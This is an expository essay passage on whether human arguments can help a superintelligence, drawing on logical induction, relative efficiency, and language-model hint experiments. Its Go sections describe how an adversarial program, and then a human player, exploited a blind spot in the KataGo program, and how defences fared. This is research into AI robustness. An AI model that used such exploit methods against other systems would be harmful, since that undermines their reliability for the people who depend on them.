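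Their result on provability induction concerns what happens before the proofs arrive. Suppose an efficient program can write down an endless sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, all of which are theorems. Let Pₙ(φₙ) be the price of the nth sentence on day n. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

It doesn't matter how long the proofs are or how late they arrive. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, nobody can prove this in general, and running it on input n takes 2ⁿ days. The nth sentence is "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". This sentence is quick to write down, but proving it may require running the program. A reasoner that has learned the pattern by day 50 is almost certain of the 50th sentence by then, although its proof will not arrive until about day 10¹⁵.

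A trader enforces this by buying a share whenever the nth sentence costs less than, say, 95 cents on day n, waiting for the proof, collecting the dollar and starting again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

For any margin of error, the theorem guarantees a day N after which the price of the nth sentence on day n stays within that margin of 1, but it sets no limit on how large N is. The guarantee also applies to whole sequences rather than to individual claims. Every claim belongs to some sequence, but the reasoner may not learn the pattern until long after the day it needed that claim.

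### A bet before and after the proof

The digits of pi are a different case, because "the digit is 7" is true for some positions and false for others. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a list of positions that become distant so fast that nobody could compute the digits in time. If one in ten of the digits on the list is a 7, and no efficient method can pick out positions where a 7 is more or less likely than usual, the price of "the nth digit on the list is 7" on day n tends to 0.1. Nobody has proved that pi's digits are unpredictable in this sense, but no useful pattern in them is known.

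Suppose a reasoner has reached that stage and can trade one ticket that pays $10 if a particular digit is 7. A dealer will buy or sell the ticket for $1. Before anyone has a proof, the ticket is worth 0.1 × $10 = $1 to the reasoner, so it expects to gain nothing by buying or by selling. A proof moves the price of "the digit is 7" to 1 or to 0. If it goes to 1, the reasoner buys the ticket and gains $9. If it goes to 0, the reasoner sells and gains $1. Seeing a proof before trading is therefore worth, on average,

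0.1 × $9 + 0.9 × $1 = $1.80.

On average, the reasoner expects the proof to leave its price unchanged, at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors learn to match their current prices to the prices they expect to have later. A proof can therefore be worth $1.80 to a reasoner that has no reason to revise its price before seeing it.

A pointer can be modelled as a theorem given to the deductive process early. Suppose the process would have published the digit on day 1,000, but someone supplies a checked proof on day 10. Assume also that the reasoner changes its price as soon as a proof appears, which the criterion allows but doesn't require on any particular day.

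| Day of the bet | Price without the early proof | Price with it | Average gain from the early proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | $0 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0 or 1 | $1.80 |
| 2,000 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | $0 |

Publishing one theorem early gives a different deductive process for the same theory, and the guarantees apply to that process as well. The price of every provable sentence still tends to 1 and that of every refutable sentence to 0, though the early proof can change the prices along the way.

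Sentences that the theory neither proves nor refutes are less straightforward, because the criterion doesn't require two logical inductors to settle on the same price for them. An early theorem could in principle have a lasting effect there. It has none if the reasoner keeps its original prices and simply conditions on the theorem T, as in ordinary probability. Its price for a sentence C is then

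Pₙ(C and T) / Pₙ(T).

Since T is a theorem, Pₙ(T) tends to 1 and Pₙ(C and T) tends to the same limit as Pₙ(C). Getting T early therefore doesn't change the limiting probability of C, even if C is undecidable.

### Why the long run is not enough

These results support the redundancy objection in two ways. First, the limit is the same with or without the pointer, so a reasoner with unlimited time gains nothing lasting from being told a theorem. Second, provability induction describes a kind of redundancy that none of versions A, B and C covers. A reasoner may lack an argument and be unable to derive it soon, but already accept its conclusion because similar claims have turned out to be true.

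In that situation, even a perfect proof may be worth very little. Suppose the reasoner gives a conclusion a probability of 0.99, and a dealer will buy or sell, for $5, a ticket that pays $10 if the conclusion is true. Without a proof, the reasoner buys the ticket and expects to gain $9.90 − $5 = $4.90. If it can see a proof or a refutation first, it gains $5 either way, so the proof adds 10 cents. At a probability of 0.5, the proof would add $5.

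But the objection holds only if the reasoner has the argument, or at least the conclusion, before it acts. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. In their example, every price is set to 0 on day 23. The same could be done for the first billion days. If a decision falls on a day fixed in advance, the logical induction criterion alone doesn't guarantee anything about what the reasoner will believe that day.

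No program can take any sentence and any margin of error and name a day after which, if the sentence is a theorem, its price will always be within that margin of 1. If a program could, we would be able to find out whether any given sentence is a theorem. We would search for a proof while checking the sentence's price after the named days for smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence has no proof, its price settles below 1, so we would eventually see it outside the margin after one of those days. This would let us decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, which no program can do.

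This impossibility covers all theorems, including those no human could ever prove, but an argument that fits in a letter is much easier to find. If its proof has 1,000 characters, the deductive process that lists proofs by length will reach it by day 1,000. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, however, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of that length. If a machine that checked them one by one became a million times faster, it could only search proofs fewer than four characters longer. Real theorem provers search far more efficiently, so the figure applies to this simple procedure and not to what a superintelligence could do.

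A defender of the objection could reply that the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the system fails, and that an actual superintelligence might have good beliefs long before any theorem guarantees that it will. That may well be true, but the objection then depends on evidence about the system's speed and methods, because a theorem about the limit doesn't show how soon the system will have good beliefs.

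### Learning that one thing entails another

Logical induction is mainly about how prices behave over many days. Pettigrew also describes how a person should revise their probabilities after learning a single logical fact, which he treats much like an observation. On this account, the proof about the digit of pi is again worth $1.80. The calculation starts from a probability of 0.1 that the digit is 7, and logical induction helps to explain where a limited reasoner could get that number.

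The bet was about the digit itself, but a logical fact can also change what someone believes about the physical world. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. Einstein's general relativity explained it, and physicists counted this as strong evidence for the theory. This is puzzling on the standard Bayesian account, because physicists were already certain of the shift, and conditioning on something already certain changes nothing.

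In 1983 Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, argued that the physicists had learned something else, namely that the theory *entails* the shift. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 0.2. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance of finding the entailment if the theory is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false (all three figures are invented). The overall chance of finding it is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. If she does find it, her probability for the theory rises to

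(0.2 × 0.6) / 0.2 = 0.6.

A ticket costs $4 and pays $10 if the theory is true. When the physicist gave the theory a probability of 0.2, the ticket was worth only $2 to her, so it was a bad buy. At 0.6 it is worth $6, so she now has a reason to buy it, even though she has made no new observation of Mercury. A logically omniscient physicist would have known about the entailment from the beginning and would have bought the ticket already.

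Philosophers disagree about whether this solves the problem of old evidence. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that approaches like Garber's can't solve it and that ordinary Bayesian theory has a straightforward solution. Later versions replace strict entailment with weaker kinds of explanation, and *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these are either unsound or under-motivated. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear how well their theory handles old evidence. In the example, the result also depends heavily on the two conditional probabilities. Learning an entailment can change a belief about the world, but if the physicist had thought the entailment equally likely whether the theory was true or false, finding it would have left her confidence in the theory at 0.2.

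### What the algorithm leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To set each day's prices, it tries one complete set of prices after another until it finds one that works. For each set, it checks what the trading firm would gain under every assignment of true and false to the sentences involved. With 100 sentences, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) assignments. Faster logical inductors may exist, and it is an open question how much speed an inductor must give up to converge earlier.

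The algorithm also doesn't "think about what to think about". It has nothing like Pandora's rule for choosing which box to open, and it can't focus on the claims that matter for a decision. Modelling a pointer as an early theorem therefore leaves out much of the value pointers had in Weitzman's setting, where a message could change which question the reasoner worked on. It also leaves out why the sender chose that theorem, which matters if the sender wants a particular decision.

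Some limits apply to every algorithm. We might want a reasoner to become certain of a general claim, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", as it sees more and more instances confirmed. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can always do this and also be coherent in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) continues the study of what computable inductive logics can't achieve.

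*Math for AI safety* (2026) applies logical induction to programs that can read one another's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. If its proof search is limited, it may stop before finding a proof. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "the other program cooperates" and revise it during the search. FairBot would then have a probability to act on if the search ended without a proof, although the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee that the probability is any good by then.

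## Superhuman Go programs and a weakness that amateurs can exploit

According to version B of the redundancy objection, a superintelligence finds whatever humans can find, whereas the theorems about logical induction compare a reasoner with betting programs. Nobody can test version B on a superintelligence yet, but programs have played Go far better than any human since the late 2010s. If these programs miss things that humans can find, then superhuman performance isn't enough to make version B true.

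### Relative efficiency

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence, has promoted a more exact form of version B called efficiency. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict.

An agent is epistemically efficient if you can't predict whether its estimates are too high or too low. If it estimates a quantity as e and the true value is x, your best guess at x − e, once you know e, is zero. An agent is instrumentally efficient if its strategy does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best one you can think of.

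This is much weaker than omniscience. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, illustrates the difference with aliens who have thousands of years more science than we do. They couldn't give the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. But we shouldn't expect them to forget how light hydrogen is and give an estimate 10 per cent too low, since they can think of hydrogen's lightness as easily as we can.

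Relative efficiency would still be enough to support the redundancy objection. Suppose an AI gives "I would lose by destroying humanity" a probability of 0.3, and someone writes a letter with an argument they think should raise this to 0.6. The writer is predicting that the AI's estimate is too low. If the AI is efficient relative to the writer, that prediction isn't reliable, and the writer should conclude that the AI has already accounted for the argument or that the argument is weaker than it looks.

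According to Arbital, a superintelligence should be efficient because any thought process we could use to predict its error "should also be accessible to the superintelligence", which could then correct the error itself. A commenter turned this into a short proof, which assumes that a superintelligence corrects every bias it knows about and is better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. Under these assumptions, it could predict any error that humans could, and would already have corrected it.

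Both arguments assume that the system has worked out whatever it could work out, but people stuck on the MT puzzle didn't think of "dreamt", though they could all have spelled it. The proof also assumes that a system far above us in some domain is better than we are at spotting its own mistakes there. A reply under the entry cites superhuman game-playing as a precedent for efficiency, so games are a fair test of these assumptions. The entry itself says that an ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as efficient, but that a human expert might occasionally see a better move.

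### How a program learned to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate spaces that the opponent can't fill.

KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Before moving, KataGo searches through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

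In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe training a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but couldn't see the network's weights. It started from random play, faced only frozen copies of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random player would have lost every game to a strong opponent, so the team began with an early, weak version of KataGo. As the attacker improved, they moved on to stronger versions and later let KataGo search more.

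A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training this attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by restricting when KataGo could pass. They then trained a new attacker, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation.

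The new attacker keeps a small group alive for a while in an area that KataGo seems to control. KataGo surrounds the group, joining its own stones into a large ring. The attacker then closes in on the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it. A human player would see the danger and defend. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

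| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. More search clearly helps, although the last two rows are based on so few games that the difference between them could be chance. KataGo's search grew about 2,400 times larger between the second row and the last, and it still lost most of its games, probably because search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network misjudges rings. Extra speed corrects this kind of mistake much more slowly than it corrects an oversight such as a missed mate in two in chess.

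The attacker isn't a strong player. Human amateurs beat it, although it beats a program that beats professionals.

#### Playing the attack by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games and then used it without help from a computer. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the same kind of attack against several leading programs.

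But a program found the weakness first. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals trained with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before the program did. A defender of version B could therefore argue that KataGo hadn't missed anything *humans* had found. In 2021 nobody could have predicted that KataGo would lose a large ring of stones, so if the definition is read literally, KataGo may have been efficient relative to humans in this respect. It stopped being efficient when people read the attacker's games, even though KataGo itself hadn't changed.

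This defence accounts only for the attacker's discovery of how to steer a game towards a ring. Human players can see without help when a ring on the board is in danger, and KataGo could not do that reliably even with ten million visits. KataGo is far better at Go than any amateur and yet worse than an informed amateur at predicting when it is about to lose, so the commenter's proof fails here too.

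### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. That network's predecessor had lost 72 per cent of its games to the attacker while using over 300,000 times as much search. The newer network was also larger and had trained for longer, so the added positions don't explain all of the improvement, but the attacker's results had declined steadily after the developers introduced them.

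The protection was narrow. After Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the improved network, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences by training new attackers against each (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

The first was the developers' own method of adding positions by hand. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they trained a Go program from scratch, replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They did this because convolutional networks start by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that they learn a local test of whether a group is safe, which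 fails for large groups.

| Defended program | Its visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% ("gift" attack) |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

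All but one of these attacks use rings. In the exception, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the move. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule prohibits.

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096, and the 42 per cent at 65,536 came from a different attacker. But humans find the differences between the rings in these attacks subtle, and can defend against one about as easily as another. KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings without gaining the general understanding that a person does.

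Since the transformer lost as well, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent without the same weaknesses. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But as with logical induction, the guarantee holds only in the limit, and a program can still make serious errors after any finite amount of training.

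Learning from an attack took far less computation than finding one. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers used 18 times as much computation as training the defender. The ratio is tiny compared with the gap between finding Cole's factors and checking them, but in both cases someone given the answer needs less computation than someone who has to find it.

According to KataGo's training site, the developers released their first official transformer networks in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in late August. These are stronger and more efficient than the earlier networks. Given how the 2024 transformer fared, the new design alone is little reason to think that rings are no longer a problem. Work on other blind spots also continues. A February 2026 update to KataGo's opening library for the 9 by 9 board corrected missed lines, and some positions previously marked as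 draws turned out to be wins or losses.

### Positions that self-play had missed

KataGo's developers were giving it positions from outside sources long before the ring attack. *Experimental Neural Nets*, the notes for an early KataGo release, describes networks for which 5 to 10 per cent of the starting material came from human games and other external sources. Some of this material came from the flying dagger, a notoriously complicated opening sequence. The developers also used "hint" positions, in which KataGo had to search a particular unexpected move more deeply than it otherwise would.

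These hints were almost pure pointers, since they directed KataGo to a move but left it to learn through its own play whether the move was good. Their general benefit is unclear. According to the release notes, the new networks might be slightly weaker against other versions of KataGo, perhaps because they also had to learn shapes that rarely arise in such games. The large gains near the end of that run came from a change in the learning rate, not from the external positions, according to KataGo's training history.

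Training on a single problem gave a clearer result. *Igo Hatsuyoron* is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713, and many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. In 2019 every leading program failed badly at it, while humans had found many of its surprising moves over years of study. *Updates and a New Run*, a post by KataGo's developer on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, describes an attempt to teach KataGo the problem. For a week, about 70 per cent of its practice games began from the problem or from positions that could arise in it, many taken from human solutions. KataGo was never given the moves that humans thought best or their judgement of who was winning.

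By the end, KataGo could analyze the problem well, though it had rediscovered one of the strangest human moves only in the last few days. It also proposed three new moves in the main line, which changed the expected result from a Black win by three points to a White win by one or two. Early human analysis seemed to support the new moves, but nobody was certain.

This is better evidence against version B than the ring attack, because people found good moves without a program's help that superhuman programs had missed. They had spent years on one position, so they hadn't outplayed the programs on equal terms. But version B isn't limited to contests on equal terms, so this is still a counterexample.

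The experiment also shows what KataGo gained from being pointed to the problem. Its previous training run had lasted 19 days and made it superhuman without teaching it this problem. Once somebody had chosen the problem, one more week of training on the same number of processors was enough. In terms of Weitzman's boxes, KataGo could open the box by itself and found more inside than the people who had pointed to it, but it had never come across the box. The developer called the experiment informal and didn't know whether KataGo would have succeeded with only the starting position, so some of the credit may belong to the human solutions that supplied the later positions.

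### What this implies for a more general system

A Go teacher could tell a beginner to count the empty points around any large ring of stones before playing elsewhere, and the beginner could use that advice in the next game. KataGo can't read, so its developers had to turn the same advice into positions and let the program play many games from them. A system that can understand a hint in words, as today's language models can, might generalise from that one sentence to every kind of ring. A pointer could then be more useful to it than to KataGo, because reading a sentence would replace a lot of training.

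A superintelligence might also have less need for someone to point out its weakness. KataGo's network doesn't change unless someone retrains it, so it can keep losing to the same trick. A system that learned from experience might lose to it only once. That helps with decisions that come up repeatedly, but not with one that can't be repeated, such as destroying a civilisation.

Defenders of version B can answer that a real superintelligence would not resemble KataGo. Arbital reserves the unqualified word "efficient" for agents that are efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain, and no known system meets that description. If we define superintelligence this way, version B is true by definition, but we would then need evidence that a particular machine meets the definition. KataGo's record shows that beating every human is not sufficient evidence, even within one game.

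#### Omniscience and headroom

None of this follows just because a superintelligence isn't omniscient. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even a mind with unlimited computing power couldn't predict some things. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days, and better measurements extend that only slightly, because each extra day requires multiplying the precision again. No instrument measures the atmosphere perfectly, so the limit applies to any forecaster. Heninger and Johnson think parts of human behaviour may be unpredictable for the same reason, which could make people harder to manipulate.

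That limit would also apply to a logically omniscient mind, because its measurements don't determine next month's weather. The essay is therefore about missing evidence, which a human argument can't supply. Humans can't forecast past the ten days either.

Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared as *superintelligence is not omniscience*, objected to what it seemed to imply. One saw nothing in it that usefully limits what a superintelligence can do, since people cope with unpredictable weather by preparing for whatever comes. Another argued that a superintelligence's lack of omniscience doesn't settle how far above humans it could be. His example was an AI that imitates ten trillion unusually smart people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, which would be far beyond us without being omniscient.

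The same distinction means that pointing out that the system isn't omniscient doesn't answer the redundancy objection, since a system can be efficient relative to us without being omniscient. Anyone defending the letters has to show that there are human arguments the system doesn't know.

One reason to think so is that what is easy for us may be hard for a mind that works differently, as with rings in Go. The transformer's failure suggests that the difference may lie less in how a mind is built than in what it has practised on. A system that has learned from a vast amount of human writing has at least encountered most of the considerations that people find obvious. It would more likely have gaps where its later training relied on its own judgement and nothing from outside challenged it, as happened with KataGo.

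The analogy with markets supports this. *If Anyone Builds It* uses share prices as an example of efficiency, explaining that they are hard to beat because anyone who knows something can trade on it, which moves the price. A market is efficient relative to an amateur investor because thousands of other people have already traded on what they know. His trades add no new information, but the first trade on a piece of news did. KataGo had no comparable way of absorbing what Go players knew until its developers started adding positions to its training. If a superintelligence becomes efficient relative to humans partly by taking in what humans have written, its efficiency doesn't show that the writing was useless.

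Knowing that gaps probably exist doesn't reveal where they are. Wang and colleagues needed more than 2,000 GPU-days of play against copies of KataGo to find one that experts had missed for three years. Someone writing a letter to a future superintelligence can't play practice games against it, so they have to guess which points that seem obvious to humans, if any, it will have overlooked.

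## Language models given hints on problems they fail unaided

Unlike KataGo, a language model can read a hint, so researchers can measure more directly how much the hint helps. They collect problems that a model keeps failing, usually in mathematics because the answers are easy to mark, then add a hint and see whether the model succeeds. Some hints are the opening lines of a worked solution, which supply part of the argument. Others only name a concept or principle to use, which is closer to a pure pointer. *KnowRL* (2026) treats hints of this second kind as a separate family of methods.

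### Hints during training

Many of these experiments concern reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem several times, and training makes it more likely to reason as it did in the attempts that reached the right answer. If every attempt fails, training has nothing to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tried to get around this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. They chose problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts. As a hint for each problem, they used the shortest opening passage of a human-written solution that let the model reach the answer at least once. If no passage worked, they used a random opening passage shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. The table shows how often the trained model solved the same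 hard problems without hints.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard problems, no hints | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard problems, with and without hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones, no hints | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| The same mixture, with hints added | 14.0% | 36.4% |
| Imitating the full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |

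The gain therefore remained after the hints were removed. It also carried over to a competition outside the training set, HMMT 2025, where single-attempt success was 37.8 per cent after training with hints and 31.0 per cent after training without them. But most of the improvement on the hard problems came from practice alone. Hints mattered more when the training set also contained many easy problems, which otherwise dominated training. Even 128 failed attempts didn't prove that the model couldn't solve a problem, since the untrained model solved 7.4 per cent of the set within 16 new attempts.

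Training the model to imitate the full solutions worked worse than giving it no solutions. Qu and colleagues think the hints helped because the model went back over their steps and so learned to reach similar points by itself. To test this, they told the model to continue from the hint without repeating or mentioning any of it. It then solved more problems with the hint and fewer without it.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, had models write their own hints. Given a problem and its correct answer, the model explained why the answer was right, then condensed the explanation into a general hint that didn't reveal the answer. During training, it received the hint only after all its attempts at the problem had failed. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't change the share of problems a model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts, but training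 with hints could raise it.

After seeing the answer, these models could identify the knowledge a problem required, even though they had failed to apply it beforehand. The most useful hints were abstract, and results got worse as the hints revealed more. Giving away the answer hurt performance, presumably because it left the model with nothing to work out. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a second model that learns to write hints and is penalized whenever a hint reveals the answer or a key intermediate result.

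### Hints with the question

A model can also receive a hint with the question, without any training. In *HintMR* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, another small model, correctly answered 46.7 per cent of questions from the NuminaMath collection without hints and 78.7 per cent with hints from a large model. The improvements were smaller on MATH-500, an easier set.

Longer hints aren't reliably better. *Hint Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model received more and more short episodes of written reasoning. The model needed no help with 36 to 50 per cent of the problems, and a few episodes were enough for a further 23 to 33 per cent. But for about 70 per cent of the problems, adding episodes sometimes turned a success into a failure. Chance may explain part of this, since a model doesn't always repeat its successes. Still, the critical steps were concentrated in the first 25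 episodes, which suggests the hints worked mainly by setting the direction of the model's reasoning.

Qu and colleagues expect that on even harder problems the model will lack the necessary knowledge, so being given the opening of a solution may not be enough.

### Facts that models know but don't combine

Such hints can work only if models fail to use things they know, and researchers have tested for that separately. In 2023 Berglund, Tong and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often couldn't answer a question that started from B. If the fact was in the prompt instead, the model could use it in both directions.

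*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a similar result for two-step inference. Four models, including GPT-4o, learned invented facts through extra training. One fact might name a person's wife and another her birthplace. The models recalled each fact perfectly. They did no better than chance when they had to combine two facts and answer immediately, but they did well when they could write out their reasoning first.

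Newer models can often take two reasoning steps without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* gives the example "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of such two-step questions right, and 34 per cent of three-step questions. Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 per cent, and its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse. The questions used real facts that appear many times in training data, so part of the improvement since 2024 may come from an easier test.

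Version A of the redundancy objection says that a system believes every consequence of what it knows. This is therefore false of these models, even for consequences two steps away. But once somebody has asked the question, a model can usually work out the answer in a line or two of written reasoning, so a hint saves very little. The failure matters more for a consequence that nobody has asked about.

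### Extra attempts instead of a hint

A model without a hint can also just try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a hint raises a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt, p, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The model then needs 7 attempts for an even chance of success, instead of about 693. The hint reduces the number of attempts needed by roughly the ratio of the two probabilities, here a factor of 100. *QuestA* (2025) contains a similar theorem, in which 10/p attempts are enough for a success rate above 99 per cent.

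Real problem sets contain some problems that a model nearly always solves and some that it almost never does. The model solves the easy ones quickly, and further attempts go to the rest. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), if enough of the problems are very hard, the share still unsolved after n attempts shrinks in proportion to n^(−α) for some number α. Halving that share then takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is four times as many if α is 0.5 and 1,024 times as many if α is 0.1.

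We can use this to estimate roughly how many extra attempts the hints were equivalent to in Qu and colleagues' experiment. After practice without hints, the model solved 13.6 per cent of the hard problems in one attempt and 32.9 per cent within 16. A power law through those two figures has an α of about 0.09. On that curve, the model would need about 87 attempts to reach the 42.5 per cent that training with hints achieved within 16. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a slightly different curve to programming problems, which gives about 55 attempts instead. Training with hints therefore helped as much as allowing between three and six times as many attempts.

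Both figures are extrapolations, though. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that results from n attempts per problem only partly determine what would happen with more than n, however many problems are tested. If the model could never solve the remaining problems unaided, no number of attempts would match the hint.

Extra attempts also help only if something can identify a correct one. The calculations above count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. That is fair when a proof checker can examine every attempt, but a model with 87 different answers and no way to check them may be no better off than with one.

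### Larger budgets for open problems

The models in these experiments are small, and their problems already had known answers. For the strongest systems, the best controlled evidence about extra computation comes from problems that nobody had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test that the research organisation Epoch AI built from 68 open conjectures, nearly all associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so there was no doubt about whether it had succeeded. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, without human guidance, and could use up to $300 and 72 hours.

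GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra many more attempts, with larger budgets and different settings.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

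Spending more solved more problems. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture in Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which he called perhaps his first serious problem. But later solutions cost much more. The first run cost about $20,000 and resolved two conjectures. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and resolved five, so each of the other three cost roughly $67,000, although some of that money went on solving the same problems again.

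A pricing error in the first run allows a cleaner comparison. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software used an older model's prices and let Astra spend between $545 and $572 on each failed attempt. Astra also resolved problem 1 in this run, but that didn't count towards its score because it cost more than $300. Nearly doubling the budget for a single attempt therefore raised the number of problems it resolved from two to three.

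A newer model made more difference. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the project's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs, produced with an unreleased model. Astra had tried and failed at least once on each of the 12 additional problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. That average covers the results OpenAI published, so it excludes the computing used on failures.

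### Where the ideas came from

Earlier claims about AI and open problems are harder to assess, because it isn't always clear what help the system had. In a 2026 lecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarise, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that people announce successes but not failures. People also rarely publish their prompts, so readers can't tell whether a skilled user steered the search. A supposedly new solution may also already exist in print.

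That last problem had already embarrassed OpenAI. Its researchers said in 2025 that a model had "found" the solution to an Erdős problem. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* explains that the model had turned up an existing solution in a literature search. This was still useful to anyone who thought the problem was open, but the model had not done the mathematics itself.

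The same article reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026. Tao judged that it did so "more or less autonomously" after some initial human feedback. Another program translated the proof into Lean and repaired minor errors. Tao thought only one or two per cent of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for AI tools to solve with minimal help. For harder ones, people still had to supply the overall strategy while the model carried out parts of the proof.

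By April that division of labour was less clear. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model produced a solution to problem 1196 in about 80 minutes. Kevin Barreto, who was about to join OpenAI, said it had used a technique that mathematicians had overlooked despite years of work on the problem. Formal checking was still under way.

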